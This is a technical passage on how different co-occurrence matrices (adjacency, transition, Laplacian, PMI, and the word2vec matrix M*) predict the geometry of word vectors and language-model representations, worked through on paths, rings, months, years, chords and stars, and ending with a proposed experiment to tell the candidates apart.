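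PMI is missing from the table because the spacing it predicts depends on the number that replaces −∞ for pairs that never co-occur. Replacing −∞ with zero gives r = 0.832, the same as the truncated logarithm. Adding 0.01 to every ratio before taking the logarithm, as Korchinski and colleagues did for Wikipedia, gives 0.653. As the replacement becomes more negative, r approaches 0.618, the value for A, because the difference between neighbours and non-neighbours outweighs any difference among the neighbours.

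### Which mode a model learns first

On this path, M* has only one positive eigenvalue, 2.03, which belongs to the left-to-right mode. The others are −1.24, −4.36 and −4.43. A tied model that fits M* with squared error therefore places the four words in order on a single line, however many dimensions the model has.

The truncated logarithm also has the left-to-right mode, but its eigenvalue of 0.91 puts it second, behind the mode (1, 1.20, 1.20, 1) with an eigenvalue of 1.32. A one-dimensional tied fit keeps only the leading mode, so words 1 and 4 get the same coordinate, as do words 2 and 3, and centring can't recover the order of the path. A two-dimensional fit includes both modes. The left-to-right pattern then becomes the first principal component, because centring removes more than 99% of the leading mode's squared length. A is similar, with a leading mode of (1, 1.62, 1.62, 1).

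An untied fit to M* gives priority to the large negative eigenvalues. The first mode it learns is the zigzag (1, −1.48, 1.48, −1), with an eigenvalue of −4.43, and the left-to-right mode comes third. If the model has balanced factors and enough dimensions for all four modes, the first principal component of its word vectors orders the words 2, 4, 1, 3. Someone who looked only at that component might conclude that the model had not learned the path, even though its inner products reproduced M* exactly.

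The same problem can occur in large graphs. Priebe and colleagues note that, in their four-group model of the brain graphs, an analysis with four dimensions and four clusters would identify all four groups from either A or the normalized matrix, given a large enough graph. Their simulations used only two of each, and the two matrices gave different groupings. Truncated embeddings can therefore disagree because they keep different modes, even if both matrices contain all the relevant information.

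### Widening the window on the path

For a window of two steps, the matrix inside DeepWalk's logarithm is proportional to (P + P²)D⁻¹, and r falls from 0.781 to exactly 0.500, the value for P. The path is bipartite, so P has a zigzag mode with eigenvalue −1. Averaging over two steps removes this mode and leaves only one that changes sign when the path is reversed, so the degree factors cannot mix it with another such mode.

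The zigzag returns at T = 3, where r is 0.709, and disappears again at T = 4. For odd windows, r approaches 0.693 as the window grows, while for even windows it stays at 0.500. This alternation occurs only when all distances have equal weight. At T = 2, word2vec's linear weights count one-step pairs twice as heavily as two-step pairs, and r is 0.667.

Taking the logarithm changes the result again. The table shows the ratios of actual to chance co-occurrence at T = 2.

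| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Word 2 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Word 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| Word 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Words 2 and 3 are neighbours, but at this window size they co-occur less often than chance predicts. In NetMF, Qiu and colleagues raise any ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence below 1 to 1, so the entry linking the two words becomes log 1 = 0. The truncated matrix then splits into two unconnected pairs, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, each with a leading eigenvalue of 0.69.

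A two-dimensional tied fit then puts the pairs on two perpendicular lines through the origin. Centring makes the contrast between the pairs the first principal component, with r = 0.706, so the words still appear in order. But the matrix no longer shows how the pairs connect. If we swapped words 3 and 4 in the original path, truncation would still leave the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} unconnected, and only the positions within the second pair would be reversed.

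M* keeps the link because it assigns negative values to ratios below 1. At T = 2, its left-to-right mode has r = 0.310, less than half the value at T = 1. The two end words never co-occur at this window size, so their entry is −2, which pushes them far apart. For M*, changing the window by one step moves the inner words about as far as switching from P_π to L_sym does at T = 1.

### Six words in a ring

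On a ring of equally frequent words, symmetry leaves much less for the matrix to decide. Suppose each entry depends only on the distance s between two positions and equals m_s. Take a wave f(x) = cos(2πkx/n), which completes k cycles around a ring of n words. The two words at distance s from x together contribute

m_s [f(x + s) + f(x − s)] = 2m_s cos(2πks/n) f(x)

The result is a multiple of f(x), whatever the value of m_s. Adding the contributions from all distances therefore also gives a multiple of f, so the wave is an eigenvector of every circulant matrix of this kind. The same holds for the sine wave, and with the same eigenvalue. For six words, the eigenvalue is

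λ_k = m_0 + 2m_1 cos(60°k) + 2m_2 cos(120°k) + m_3 cos(180°k)

Karkada and colleagues apply this argument to words spaced equally on a ring or a higher-dimensional periodic lattice. They find that a wave with eigenvalue λ has amplitude √(2λ/n) in the word vectors, so the matrix determines the size of each wave but not its shape.

The eigenvalues differ considerably in size, as the table shows for the six-word ring. The one-cycle and two-cycle columns each represent a pair of modes.

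| Matrix | Constant | One cycle | Two cycles | Zigzag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| P | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| L_rw, L_sym | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| M*, T = 1 | −6 | 3 | −3 | −6 |
| Truncated logarithm, T = 1 | 2.20 | 1.10 | −1.10 | −2.20 |
| M*, T = 2 | −1.37 | 3.09 | −1.71 | 1.03 |
| Truncated logarithm, T = 2 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.41 |

A tied fit to M* at T = 1 keeps only the one-cycle pair and puts the words on a circle of radius 1. A tied fit to A also keeps the constant mode, so it needs three dimensions, and its circle has a radius of 0.58. After centring, the two circles differ only in radius. An experiment that finds a circle therefore can't distinguish M* from A unless it also measures the radius or the uncentred vectors.

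With an untied fit, the circle is harder to find. For both A and M* at T = 1, the zigzag is the first principal component of the balanced word vectors. The one-cycle and two-cycle pairs tie for the next four components because their eigenvalues have the same absolute value. PCA can return any perpendicular axes in that four-dimensional space, so a plot of two of these components may not show a circle.

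At T = 2, the one-cycle pair is the strongest in M* whether or not the model has tied weights, but the zigzag's eigenvalue is now positive, so a tied model learns it as a third component. The zigzag's eigenvalue is zero in the average of P and P², and the transformation from ratios to M* makes it positive. Opposite words on the ring are three steps apart and never co-occur at T = 2, so their entry is −2. The zigzag gives opposite words opposite signs, so these negative entries raise its eigenvalue. The filter on P's eigenvalues alone would therefore give the wrong number of visible modes, even on a perfectly symmetric graph.

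### A frequent word on the ring

Suppose word 1 becomes twice as frequent as the other ring words, while PMI still depends only on distance. For example, let the corpus have a total count of 300, with 20 for word 1 and 10 for each of the other ring words. Word 1 co-occurs twice with each neighbour, and the other neighbouring pairs co-occur once. The ratio is 2 × 300/(20 × 10) = 3 for word 1 and a neighbour, and 1 × 300/(10 × 10) = 3 for the other neighbouring pairs. The ring's block of M* therefore stays the same.

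This example needs words outside the ring to supply the remaining counts, because with only the six ring words, doubling word 1's counts would also raise its neighbours' totals. The ratio would then be 2.67 for the pairs 1–2 and 2–3 but 4 for the pair 3–4, so PMI would no longer be circulant.

The raw counts no longer have the ring's symmetry. Their largest eigenvalue is 3.05, and its eigenvector, (1.31, 1, 0.42, 0.27, 0.42, 1), is largest at word 1 and its neighbours. The two one-cycle eigenvalues, which were both 1, are now 1.31 and 1. A tied fit to the ring's block of A still shows a ring after centring, but the ring is about 24% longer along the axis through words 1 and 4 than it was with equal frequencies.

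Dividing by degree once doesn't fully restore the symmetry. In D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), the entry is 0.141 for word 1 and a neighbour but 0.1 for the other neighbouring pairs. In P, a step between neighbours has probability 0.2 if it leads to word 1 and 0.1 otherwise. Only matrices that divide by both words' totals, such as D⁻¹AD⁻¹, PMI and M*, remain circulant here.

But a circulant block doesn't guarantee a circle when a model factorizes the whole vocabulary, because the full M* has negative eigenvalues. For this case, Karkada and colleagues assume instead that the positive and negative parts of the full M* each depend only on distance within the ring. An untied model with balanced factors and enough dimensions then still learns waves, but each wave's amplitude comes from the sum of the two parts.

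### When the candidates agree

A small change to the path separates the effect of unequal degrees from that of the logarithm. If each end word also co-occurs with itself once, a walker at an end stays there half the time, and all four words have degree 2. At T = 1, every matrix in the first table then gives r = 0.414. L is unchanged because self-counts do not affect it, and the other matrices now share its eigenvectors. The logarithm and M* preserve these eigenvectors because the ratio takes only two values, 2 and 0, so any function of it is a linear combination of A and a matrix of ones.

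At T = 2, the ratios take five values. Without a logarithm, r is still 0.414, since powers of P keep its eigenvectors. M* gives 0.351 and the truncated logarithm gives 0.461. Equal degrees therefore make A, P and the Laplacians agree, but entrywise transformations can still change the result. On the ring, symmetry prevents this because applying a function to each entry of a circulant matrix gives another circulant matrix.

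The candidate matrices agree on directions when degrees and frequencies are equal and symmetry is strong enough to fix the modes, though they can still order the modes differently. The ring's rotations and reflections are strong enough, since they fix every wave up to a choice of starting point. The path's reversal symmetry is too weak, because it fixes which modes change sign but leaves r free.

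A and L_sym can have the same eigenvectors even when node degrees differ. Pham and Gallagher (2026), in *The ASE-LSE Disagreement Landscape*, proved that D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) is a multiple of A on a connected, unweighted graph exactly when either the graph is regular or its nodes form two groups with edges only between them and equal degrees within each group. A star meets the second condition, so A and L_sym have the same eigenvectors on it, even though L and L_rw have different ones. The four-word path doesn't, because each of its two groups contains an end word and an inner word, whose degrees differ.

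At the other extreme, Pham and Gallagher show that the leading eigenvectors of A and the normalized matrix can be almost perpendicular. Their example is a triangle with a long tail of nodes. The leading eigenvector of A concentrates on the triangle, and each entry along the tail is about 0.62 times the one before. The normalized matrix's leading eigenvector has entries √d_i, so it spreads over the whole tail. This comparison involves only the mode that reflects degree, but predictions about a representation's shape usually concern the modes after it.

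### Small eigenvalue gaps

The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far an eigenvector can turn when one matrix replaces another. Let M and M′ be symmetric matrices, and let θ be the angle between their j-th eigenvectors when we order the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give the bound

sin θ ≤ 2‖M − M′‖ / gap

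Here ‖M − M′‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference, and the gap is the distance from M's j-th eigenvalue to its nearest neighbour in M's spectrum. The j-th eigenvectors of M and M′ are nearly parallel when the matrices differ by much less than the gap. Earlier versions of the theorem also required a gap between the eigenvalues of one matrix and those of the other.

When the gap is small, a modest difference between two matrices can completely change the direction of the leading eigenvector. Suppose M is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and M′ is diagonal with entries 1.99 and 2. The entries differ by 1.01 and 1, about half the gap of 2 between M's eigenvalues, but the leading eigenvectors are perpendicular. Yu and colleagues use matrices of this form to show that the constant 2 in the bound can't be made smaller.

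The smooth modes are at the top of A's spectrum and at the bottom of L's, so one spectrum has to be flipped and rescaled before A is compared with a Laplacian. *Extending the Davis-Kahan theorem for comparing eigenvectors of two symmetric matrices I* (Lutzeyer and Walden, 2019) first applies a polynomial to one matrix, which changes its eigenvalues but keeps its eigenvectors. A linear polynomial is often enough. On 25 random regular graphs of 300 nodes, the ordinary Davis-Kahan bound on the difference between the eigenvectors of L and L_sym was above zero, although the eigenvectors are identical. After rescaling, the bound was exactly zero.

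For A and L, a suitable replacement for L is cI − L, where c is halfway between the smallest and largest degree. Its difference from A is D − cI, so the bound becomes

sin θ ≤ (d_max − d_min) / gap

On the original four-word path, the numerator is 1. The left-to-right mode of A has eigenvalue 0.618 and the nearest other eigenvalue is 1.618, so the gap is also 1 and the bound on sin θ is 1, which excludes nothing. However, the mode with eigenvalue 1.618 keeps its values when the path is reversed, whereas the left-to-right mode changes sign, so the two can't mix in either matrix. Counting only the modes that change sign, the gap is 2.236 and the bound falls to 0.45. The actual value of sin θ is 0.16.

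If two eigenvalues are equal, as for the sine and cosine on a ring, the directions of their individual eigenvectors are arbitrary within the plane they span. The plane can still be stable if both eigenvalues are far from the rest. So for a ring, it makes more sense to compare planes than to match the first principal component to a cosine and the second to a sine.

In *Extending the Davis–Kahan theorem for comparing eigenvectors of two symmetric matrices II* (2019), Lutzeyer and Walden compared such planes, taken from the second and third eigenvectors of A, L and L_sym, on 25 random graphs. Each graph had 300 nodes in three equal groups, with an edge probability of 0.6 within groups and 0.1 between them. The bound was much lower for the pair A and L_sym than for either pair that included L. Bounds for the pairs with L also rose with the difference between the largest and smallest degree, while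 the measured distances between the planes stayed roughly constant. The eigenvectors may be similar even when the bound is large, so it is worth computing them to check.

Pham and Gallagher also derived a bound specific to A and the normalized matrix. The bound grows with the spread of degrees and shrinks as the gap widens, and disagreement followed the same pattern across thousands of simulated graphs. However, the bound can be very loose. For two dimensions on the four-word path, it is about 7.9, but the quantity it limits cannot exceed √2.

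Gaps between eigenvalues tend to grow when many words share the same pattern. Karkada and colleagues show that if N words lie on a ring and their association varies smoothly with distance, the leading eigenvalues and the gaps between those of different waves grow in proportion to N. Changing a fixed number of entries, such as those for a few words, then has a vanishing effect on the leading modes as N increases. But replacing M* with A or L can alter the entries for all N words, so the difference between the matrices can grow along with the gaps. A large vocabulary therefore doesn't by itself make the choice of matrix unimportant.

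## What months, years and places in language models can and cannot tell apart

Some families of words in ordinary text come close to the rings and paths of the last section. The months form a ring, and historical years form a long path. In February 2026, Karkada and colleagues used such families to predict the shapes of word vectors from text statistics. They assume that the probability of finding words i and j together is

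P_ij = P_i P_j · C(distance)

where P_i is the frequency of word i, and the distance is the time between two months or years or the map distance between two places. M* depends only on P_ij/(P_i P_j), so under this assumption its entries depend only on distance. For the months, M* is then circulant, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines.

Predicting the size of each wave requires a specific function of distance. In Wikipedia text, the months' and years' entries of M* fall off roughly exponentially. Suppose the words are evenly spaced from −1 to 1 and two words at distance x have the entry e^(−x/σ), where σ is the range of the association. On a ring, the entry also includes the longer ways around. With many words, a wave cos(kx) or sin(kx) then has an amplitude proportional to

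√(2σ/(1 + σ²k²))

A wave that completes n cycles around the ring has k = πn. With σ = 1, the waves with one, two and three cycles have amplitudes in the ratio 1 : 0.52 : 0.35. The pair of one-cycle waves is the strongest and forms the circle, which the two-cycle wave bends into a saddle in three-dimensional plots.

The amplitude formula is the same for an open sequence such as years, but the values of k are no longer multiples of π. With σ = 1, the first three values are 2.03, 3.29 and 4.91. The first two components trace an open loop, and higher components add ripples to it.

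### Fitted curves and predicted shapes

For months and years, Karkada and colleagues fitted the exponential curve to M*, which they measured on 2.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They didn't fit it to any word vectors, so the order and relative sizes of the waves are predictions. For the 48 contiguous US states, they picked the curve 10e^(−d/20) by eye, with d roughly in degrees of latitude. They computed the eigenvectors for the states numerically because the states don't form a regular lattice.

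The paper compares the predictions with word embeddings and the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. The prompts are short phrases such as "The month of the year is January". For the states, the paper also uses EmbeddingGemma, which turns whole sentences into vectors. The predicted and actual plots look alike in all three domains, but it gives no numerical score for the comparison with the language models.

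The exceptions have plausible causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers heavily. Gemma's tokenizer splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar vectors. Gemma's leading component for the states separates one-token names from two-token names such as "New York". Karkada and colleagues left that component out of the plots.

The word embeddings can't be used to test whether M* is the right matrix. Karkada and colleagues made them by diagonalizing M*, not by running word2vec, so the embeddings' agreement with the theory shows that M* on Wikipedia has nearly the assumed symmetry. Storan and colleagues also built all their text-based embeddings from M*, as did *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. In these papers, only the vectors from trained neural networks test the choice of matrix independently,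 and none of the papers compares them with a Laplacian, a transition matrix or raw counts.

### Why a circle is weak evidence

The months form a nearly evenly spaced ring. In a Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens, Storan and colleagues replaced each entry for a pair of months in M* with the average over all pairs separated by the same interval, and these averages explained 87% of the variation. The vectors of neighbouring months were a median of 31 degrees apart, compared with 30 on an evenly spaced ring. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days of the week, where even spacing would give 51.

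With this much symmetry, nearly every candidate matrix has eigenvectors that trace a circle. The circle is still evidence against fits that learn rough patterns first, such as a squared-error fit to L or an untied fit to a table that counts only adjacent months.

The circle also appears in quite different models. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) represents short stretches of text by the words they contain, ignoring order. PCA on these data gives circular structures for calendar words, and so does an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the data. PCA uses the covariance, which for word presence is P_ij − P_i P_j, with no logarithm or division by word frequency.

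In *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, Du, He and Su (2026) treat a model's output vectors and context vectors as free variables of limited total length and minimize the next-token loss, without using co-occurrence counts. Suppose the model has to answer "Starting on Monday, when will you finish the project?" with a day, and the right probabilities shift by one day when the prompt says Tuesday. Du and colleagues prove that the optimal output vectors then have a circulant Gram matrix, and so do the optimal context vectors. The output vectors of Mistral-7B approximately show this pattern.

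A circle doesn't show how the model uses the months either. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle but works out "six months after August" with the base-10 features it uses to add ordinary numbers. This makes text statistics a more plausible source of the circle than calendar arithmetic, but many matrices can summarize those statistics.

### Amplitudes and open ends

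The strengths of the waves are more informative than the circle, because a rival matrix could have the same waves with different relative strengths. In the sample used by Storan and colleagues, the months' block of M* has eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the one-cycle pair and 0.88 and 0.76 for the two-cycle pair. Exact symmetry would make the eigenvalues within each pair equal. Here the ring is about 17% longer along one axis than the other, and the two-cycle pair is on average 44% as strong as the one-cycle pair.

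These ratios depend on the diagonal, where the exponential curve of Karkada and colleagues fits poorly. They point out that adding a constant to every diagonal entry shifts all eigenvalues equally and so preserves their order. But the shift changes their ratios. For example, adding 1 to eigenvalues of 4 and 1 changes the ratio of their amplitudes from 2 to 1.58. The diagonal contains each word's co-occurrence with itself, which L does not depend on, so researchers who test amplitudes have to state how they treat these entries.

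Open sequences can also distinguish between matrices that agree on a ring. Suppose that the sequence is long and only neighbouring years co-occur, all equally often. The smoothest pattern that changes sign between the two halves is then sin(kx) for both A and L, but k differs. The table includes two exponential curves for comparison. For the years 1700 to 2020, σ = 1 means a range of 160 years and σ = 0.1 means a range of 16 years.

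| Matrix | k | Value at the last year, relative to the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L, neighbouring years only | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| Exponential, σ = 1 | 2.03 | 0.90 |
| Exponential, σ = 0.1 | 2.86 | 0.28 |
| A, neighbouring years only | 3.14 | 0 |

For L, the first and last years are the farthest apart, while for A they both return to the middle. The exponential curves fall between these extremes, depending on their range. The shape at the ends of the sequence therefore helps distinguish these cases, as long as σ comes from the text and not from the vectors the theory is supposed to predict.

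Karkada and colleagues also show that a linear probe can read the year from the leading components, and that its error shrinks as it uses more of them. The same would hold for any matrix whose leading modes are slow waves, so this result doesn't favour M* over other such matrices.

### Twelve months or the whole vocabulary

The months' 12×12 block and the whole vocabulary would give the same predictions if M* had no negative eigenvalues and the vectors had enough dimensions. On Wikipedia, however, about half of the eigenvalues of M* are negative.

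For an untied model with balanced factors and enough dimensions, the word vectors' Gram matrix is |M*|, which has the eigenvectors of M* and the absolute values of its eigenvalues. The months' vectors therefore follow the months' block of |M*|. Computing that block requires the counts for all 25,000 words, because every mode of the full matrix contributes to it. Karkada and colleagues found that the months' blocks of M*, |M*| and the positive and negative parts of M* are all nearly circulant, so they have the same waves but with different strengths. They took their fitted curves from the block of M*, which they say is why their theory usually mispredicts the overall size of the vectors, though the relative sizes of the waves still matched.

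For less symmetric words, using the block instead of the whole vocabulary could change the eigenvectors too. Comparing A with M* would then be misleading if one came from the block and the other from the whole vocabulary.

### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues showed the role of the other words by erasing the months' block. They set P_ij to P_i P_j for every pair of months, which makes all 144 of the block's entries in M* zero, and factorized the full table of 25,000 words into 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the correct order in a PCA that left out May because of its other meaning. The inner products of the months' vectors were close to the original values of the erased entries.

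This differs from removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, which is how the paper's abstract describes it. Removing those sentences would also reduce other words' counts, and a pair of months that never co-occurred would have an entry of −2 instead of 0.

A table of four words shows how the erased pattern can return. "January" matches "snow" and "July" matches "beach", with an entry of 1 for each matching pair and −1 for each mismatched pair. "Snow" and "beach" have 1 with themselves and −1 with each other. The months' own block is all zeros, so that block alone predicts no difference between January and July. The full table's only nonzero eigenvalues are 3.24 and −1.24. In a tied model, the positive mode puts January at 0.67 and July at −0.67. A tied model can't represent the negative mode, which cancels this contrast in the full table. In a balanced untied model, the negative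 mode pushes the two months even farther apart.

The circle also reappeared in a table of only 22 words: the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal helper words. Using the number words "one" to "seventeen" as helpers did not restore the order. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of helper words. Karkada and colleagues chose the seasonal helpers by how their vectors lined up with the months, which favours words that will restore the circle. Random words from the vocabulary also reduced the error, but more slowly.

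### The shared season and word frequency

To explain the recovery, Karkada and colleagues assume that the time of year influences many words at once. At time t, word i appears with probability P(i)[1 + g(t − t_i)], where t_i is its peak season and g averages to zero over the year. If words appear independently once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

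where K is the average of the product of the two words' seasonal curves. The distance assumption therefore follows from the model.

Suppose, for example, that every word's frequency rises and falls by half its average. Two words with the same peak then co-occur at r = 1.125 times the chance level, and two with opposite peaks at r = 0.875 times. Since PMI is approximately r − 1, each of the two annual modes has an eigenvalue of about 0.75 for the twelve months alone and 62.5 for 1,000 seasonal words. Erasing the months' block from the larger matrix changes that matrix by at most about 0.75, so its leading eigenvectors barely change.

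Word frequency could also separate the candidates in this model, although Karkada and colleagues don't use the model for this. With this single annual wave, the entries of A are proportional to P_i P_j [1 + c·cos(t_i − t_j)], where t is an angle. A tied fit to A gives each word a vector whose length is proportional to its frequency, apart from a factor that depends on its season. For D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), the length is proportional to the square root of frequency if the seasons balance out over the vocabulary. For the eigenvectors of P and for PMI and M*, a word's position depends only on its season. A month twice as common as another would therefore have a vector about twice as long under A, 1.4 times as long under the normalized matrix, and equally long under PMI.

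The real months are too similar in frequency to make this easy to see. In Storan and colleagues' sample, which excludes the verb "may", the months' counts range from 2,771 to 3,650. The lengths would vary by about 32% under A and 15% under the normalized matrix, and differences this small are hard to separate from other irregularities.

"May" is far more uneven, with 19,115 occurrences in the same sample, only about 16% of which look like the month. Leaving the verb in lowered the average match between predicted and actual vectors from 0.96 to 0.90. Karkada and colleagues left May out when they computed the principal components of the word embeddings. Both decisions make sense for a test of symmetry, but they remove the month that departs from it most. In Gemma, May lies off the circle when the prompt is only the month's name, but the distortion fades when the prompt makes clear that May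 is a month. No matrix built from a table of spelling counts can predict both results.

### Words with unequal numbers of neighbours

Hierarchies give a clearer contrast because general and specific words have different numbers of neighbours. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry* assumes that M* depends only on the distance between two words in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts by "is a" relations. It proves that if M* is positive and falls with distance, the leading mode varies only with depth in the tree, and the next modes separate large branches before small ones.

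A seven-word tree has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and two specific words below each of those, such as "flower" under "plant". Every candidate matrix has a mode that gives plants and animals opposite signs, but the candidates differ in how far "flower" lies along that direction compared with "plant". The values for A, P and L use this tree as the graph, and the value for M* uses the exponential curve the paper fitted to Wikipedia.

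| Matrix | Position of "flower" if "plant" is at 1 |
| --- | --- |
| A | 0.71 |
| M*, fitted curve | 0.87 |
| P | 1.22 |
| L | 1.37 |

The general word lies farther out than the specific word under A and M*, but closer in under P and L. The patterns of A and L still have a cosine similarity of 0.95, so a coarse measure of agreement would not detect this difference.

The paper sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each top word and compared the leading eigenvectors of M*'s fitted curve with those of the word vectors. The eigenvectors matched much better than they did with shuffled labels, both for embeddings built from M* and for the output vectors of Gemma 2B. But all four patterns in the table would beat shuffled labels, so a rival matrix would be a more useful baseline for this question.

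### Chords and stars

In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory from rings and lattices to general symmetry groups. A group is a set of relabellings that one can combine and undo, such as moving every month forward by the same number of places. If M* stays the same under every relabelling in a group, its eigenvectors come from the group's irreducible representations, which are the smallest sets of patterns that the relabellings mix only with one another. For the months, these are the pairs of sines and cosines.

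The musical experiment uses the 24 major and minor triads, which are three-note chords. One relabelling moves every chord up a semitone, and another swaps major and minor chords while reversing the direction of the scale. Storan and colleagues built M* from about 24,000 chords in 371 Bach chorales. Requiring M* to stay the same under both relabellings reduces its 300 independent values to 19 but preserves 82% of its variation. Requiring this only for the semitone shifts leaves 26 independent values and preserves 83%.

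In the two strongest dimensions, the major and minor chords form two circles of equal radius. Each semitone moves a chord by 150 degrees, so a musical fifth, which is seven semitones, moves it by 1,050 degrees, 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours on each circle, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 in this plane, and 0.94 and 0.80 in the next two planes.

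Storan and colleagues found the same pattern in ChordBERT, a small Transformer trained on chord sequences, with a cosine similarity of 0.91. Randomly relabelling the chords gave an average of 0.29. They chose the third layer because its first two components showed the predicted pattern most strongly, so 0.91 is probably somewhat high for the model as a whole.

Symmetry alone doesn't predict the circle of fifths, because it equally allows the strongest circle to follow the order of semitones. The eigenvalues determine which circle is strongest, and they depend on the corpus, the window and the matrix. When Storan and colleagues changed the window, the angles in the two strongest planes stayed nearly constant while the eigenvalues shifted noticeably.

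Symmetry doesn't determine the angle between the major and minor circles either. That angle comes from the eigenvectors of a 2×2 table of averages over M*, and another matrix with the same symmetry would generally give a different angle. Chords are therefore more informative than months, because two candidate matrices can predict different shapes for chords even when both have the full symmetry.

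The celestial experiment uses 188 stars and constellations. Earlier researchers had found that several language models arrange them roughly on a sphere. If M* depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, its eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines on a sphere. The three simplest harmonics reproduce the sphere, and five finer ones should come next.

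In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the angle between two objects in the sky explained 49% of the variation in the inner products. The first four components mostly contained the simplest harmonics, and the next four mostly contained the second set. Predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 for the first set and 0.73 for the second, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 when the objects were shuffled. Five of the seven models tested had roughly this order, but GPT-OSS-120B showed hardly any of it.

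Evidence from text is weaker here. General Wikipedia text showed no relation between M* and positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues therefore searched 24 old astronomy books for ones where objects close together in the sky have high entries in M*, and found four. Embeddings from those four books matched the simplest harmonics with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. The selection criterion favours this pattern, so the result shows that such text exists but does not show that it is typical of the models' training text. In simulations, a corpus 32 to 64 times as large would have matched the language model's score.

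The sky also involves a choice of matrix that doesn't arise with the months. The objects are unevenly spread, so Storan and colleagues gave those in crowded regions less weight before computing eigenvectors. This resembles the density correction in diffusion maps. A model may not apply this correction, so a comparison should include the weighted matrix as one candidate.

### A test that could separate the candidates

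No published test appears to compute raw counts, PMI, M*, transition matrices and Laplacians from the same text and compare each with a language model's vectors. The closest studies make only part of this comparison. Korchinski and colleagues compared the ratio table with its logarithm, and the 2025 paper by Karkada and colleagues compared M* with two versions of PMI. Both studies scored the results mainly on analogies, and neither included a Laplacian.

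A better test would start with families of words whose frequencies and numbers of neighbours differ widely, such as years, cities and WordNet branches. Before looking at any model, researchers should check how much the candidate matrices' predictions differ for each family. If two matrices give nearly identical predictions for the months, no measurement of the months can tell them apart.

Every candidate should come from the same corpus, ideally the model's training text, with the same vocabulary and tokens. The researchers should make each prediction twice, once from the family's own block and once from the whole vocabulary, cut to the model's number of dimensions. They should then subtract the family's average from both the predicted vectors and the model's vectors. If they drop a component from one candidate, as with the two-token state names, they should apply the same rule to all the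 others.

Comparing the spaces spanned by the first few components is safer than matching components one by one, because components with similar eigenvalues mix easily. Let the columns of U and V be orthonormal bases for the predicted space and the model's space, respectively. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles between the two spaces. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry* averages the squares of these cosines, which gives 1 for identical spaces. For three components of 48 states, two random centred spaces would score about 0.06. The relevant result is the difference between two matrices' scores, with an uncertainty estimated by resampling the corpus.

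This score ignores the strengths of the modes, so the spectra need a separate comparison. A matrix could predict the right spaces but the wrong amplitudes, for instance because the model weights errors differently or stopped training early. A single combined score would not show which prediction had failed.

The candidates also have adjustable settings, including the window, its weights, the treatment of pairs that never co-occur and the strength of any density correction, and a matrix with more settings has more chances to fit. The researchers could choose the settings on some families, such as months and states, and test them unchanged on others, such as years and cities. Storan and colleagues did something similar with the chorales. They imposed seven symmetries on M* from half of the music and used the results to predict the embeddings from the other half. The unconstrained M* did slightly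 better than the rest with plenty of data, but the version with both chord symmetries scored 0.89 after 12 chorales, while the unconstrained one needed about 50 to reach that score. This procedure guards against fitting noise in one sample, but it compares symmetries of a single matrix and always tests the same 24 chords.

A more direct experiment, possible with small models, would be to replace a random half of the occurrences of "July" with a placeholder word and retrain the model. This halves July's count with every other word and its total count, so on average the ratio r, PMI and M* stay the same for July and the remaining words. In a full tied fit, July's vector should shrink to half its length if the model factorizes A, shrink to about 0.71 of its length if it factorizes D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), and keep its length if it factorizes M*.
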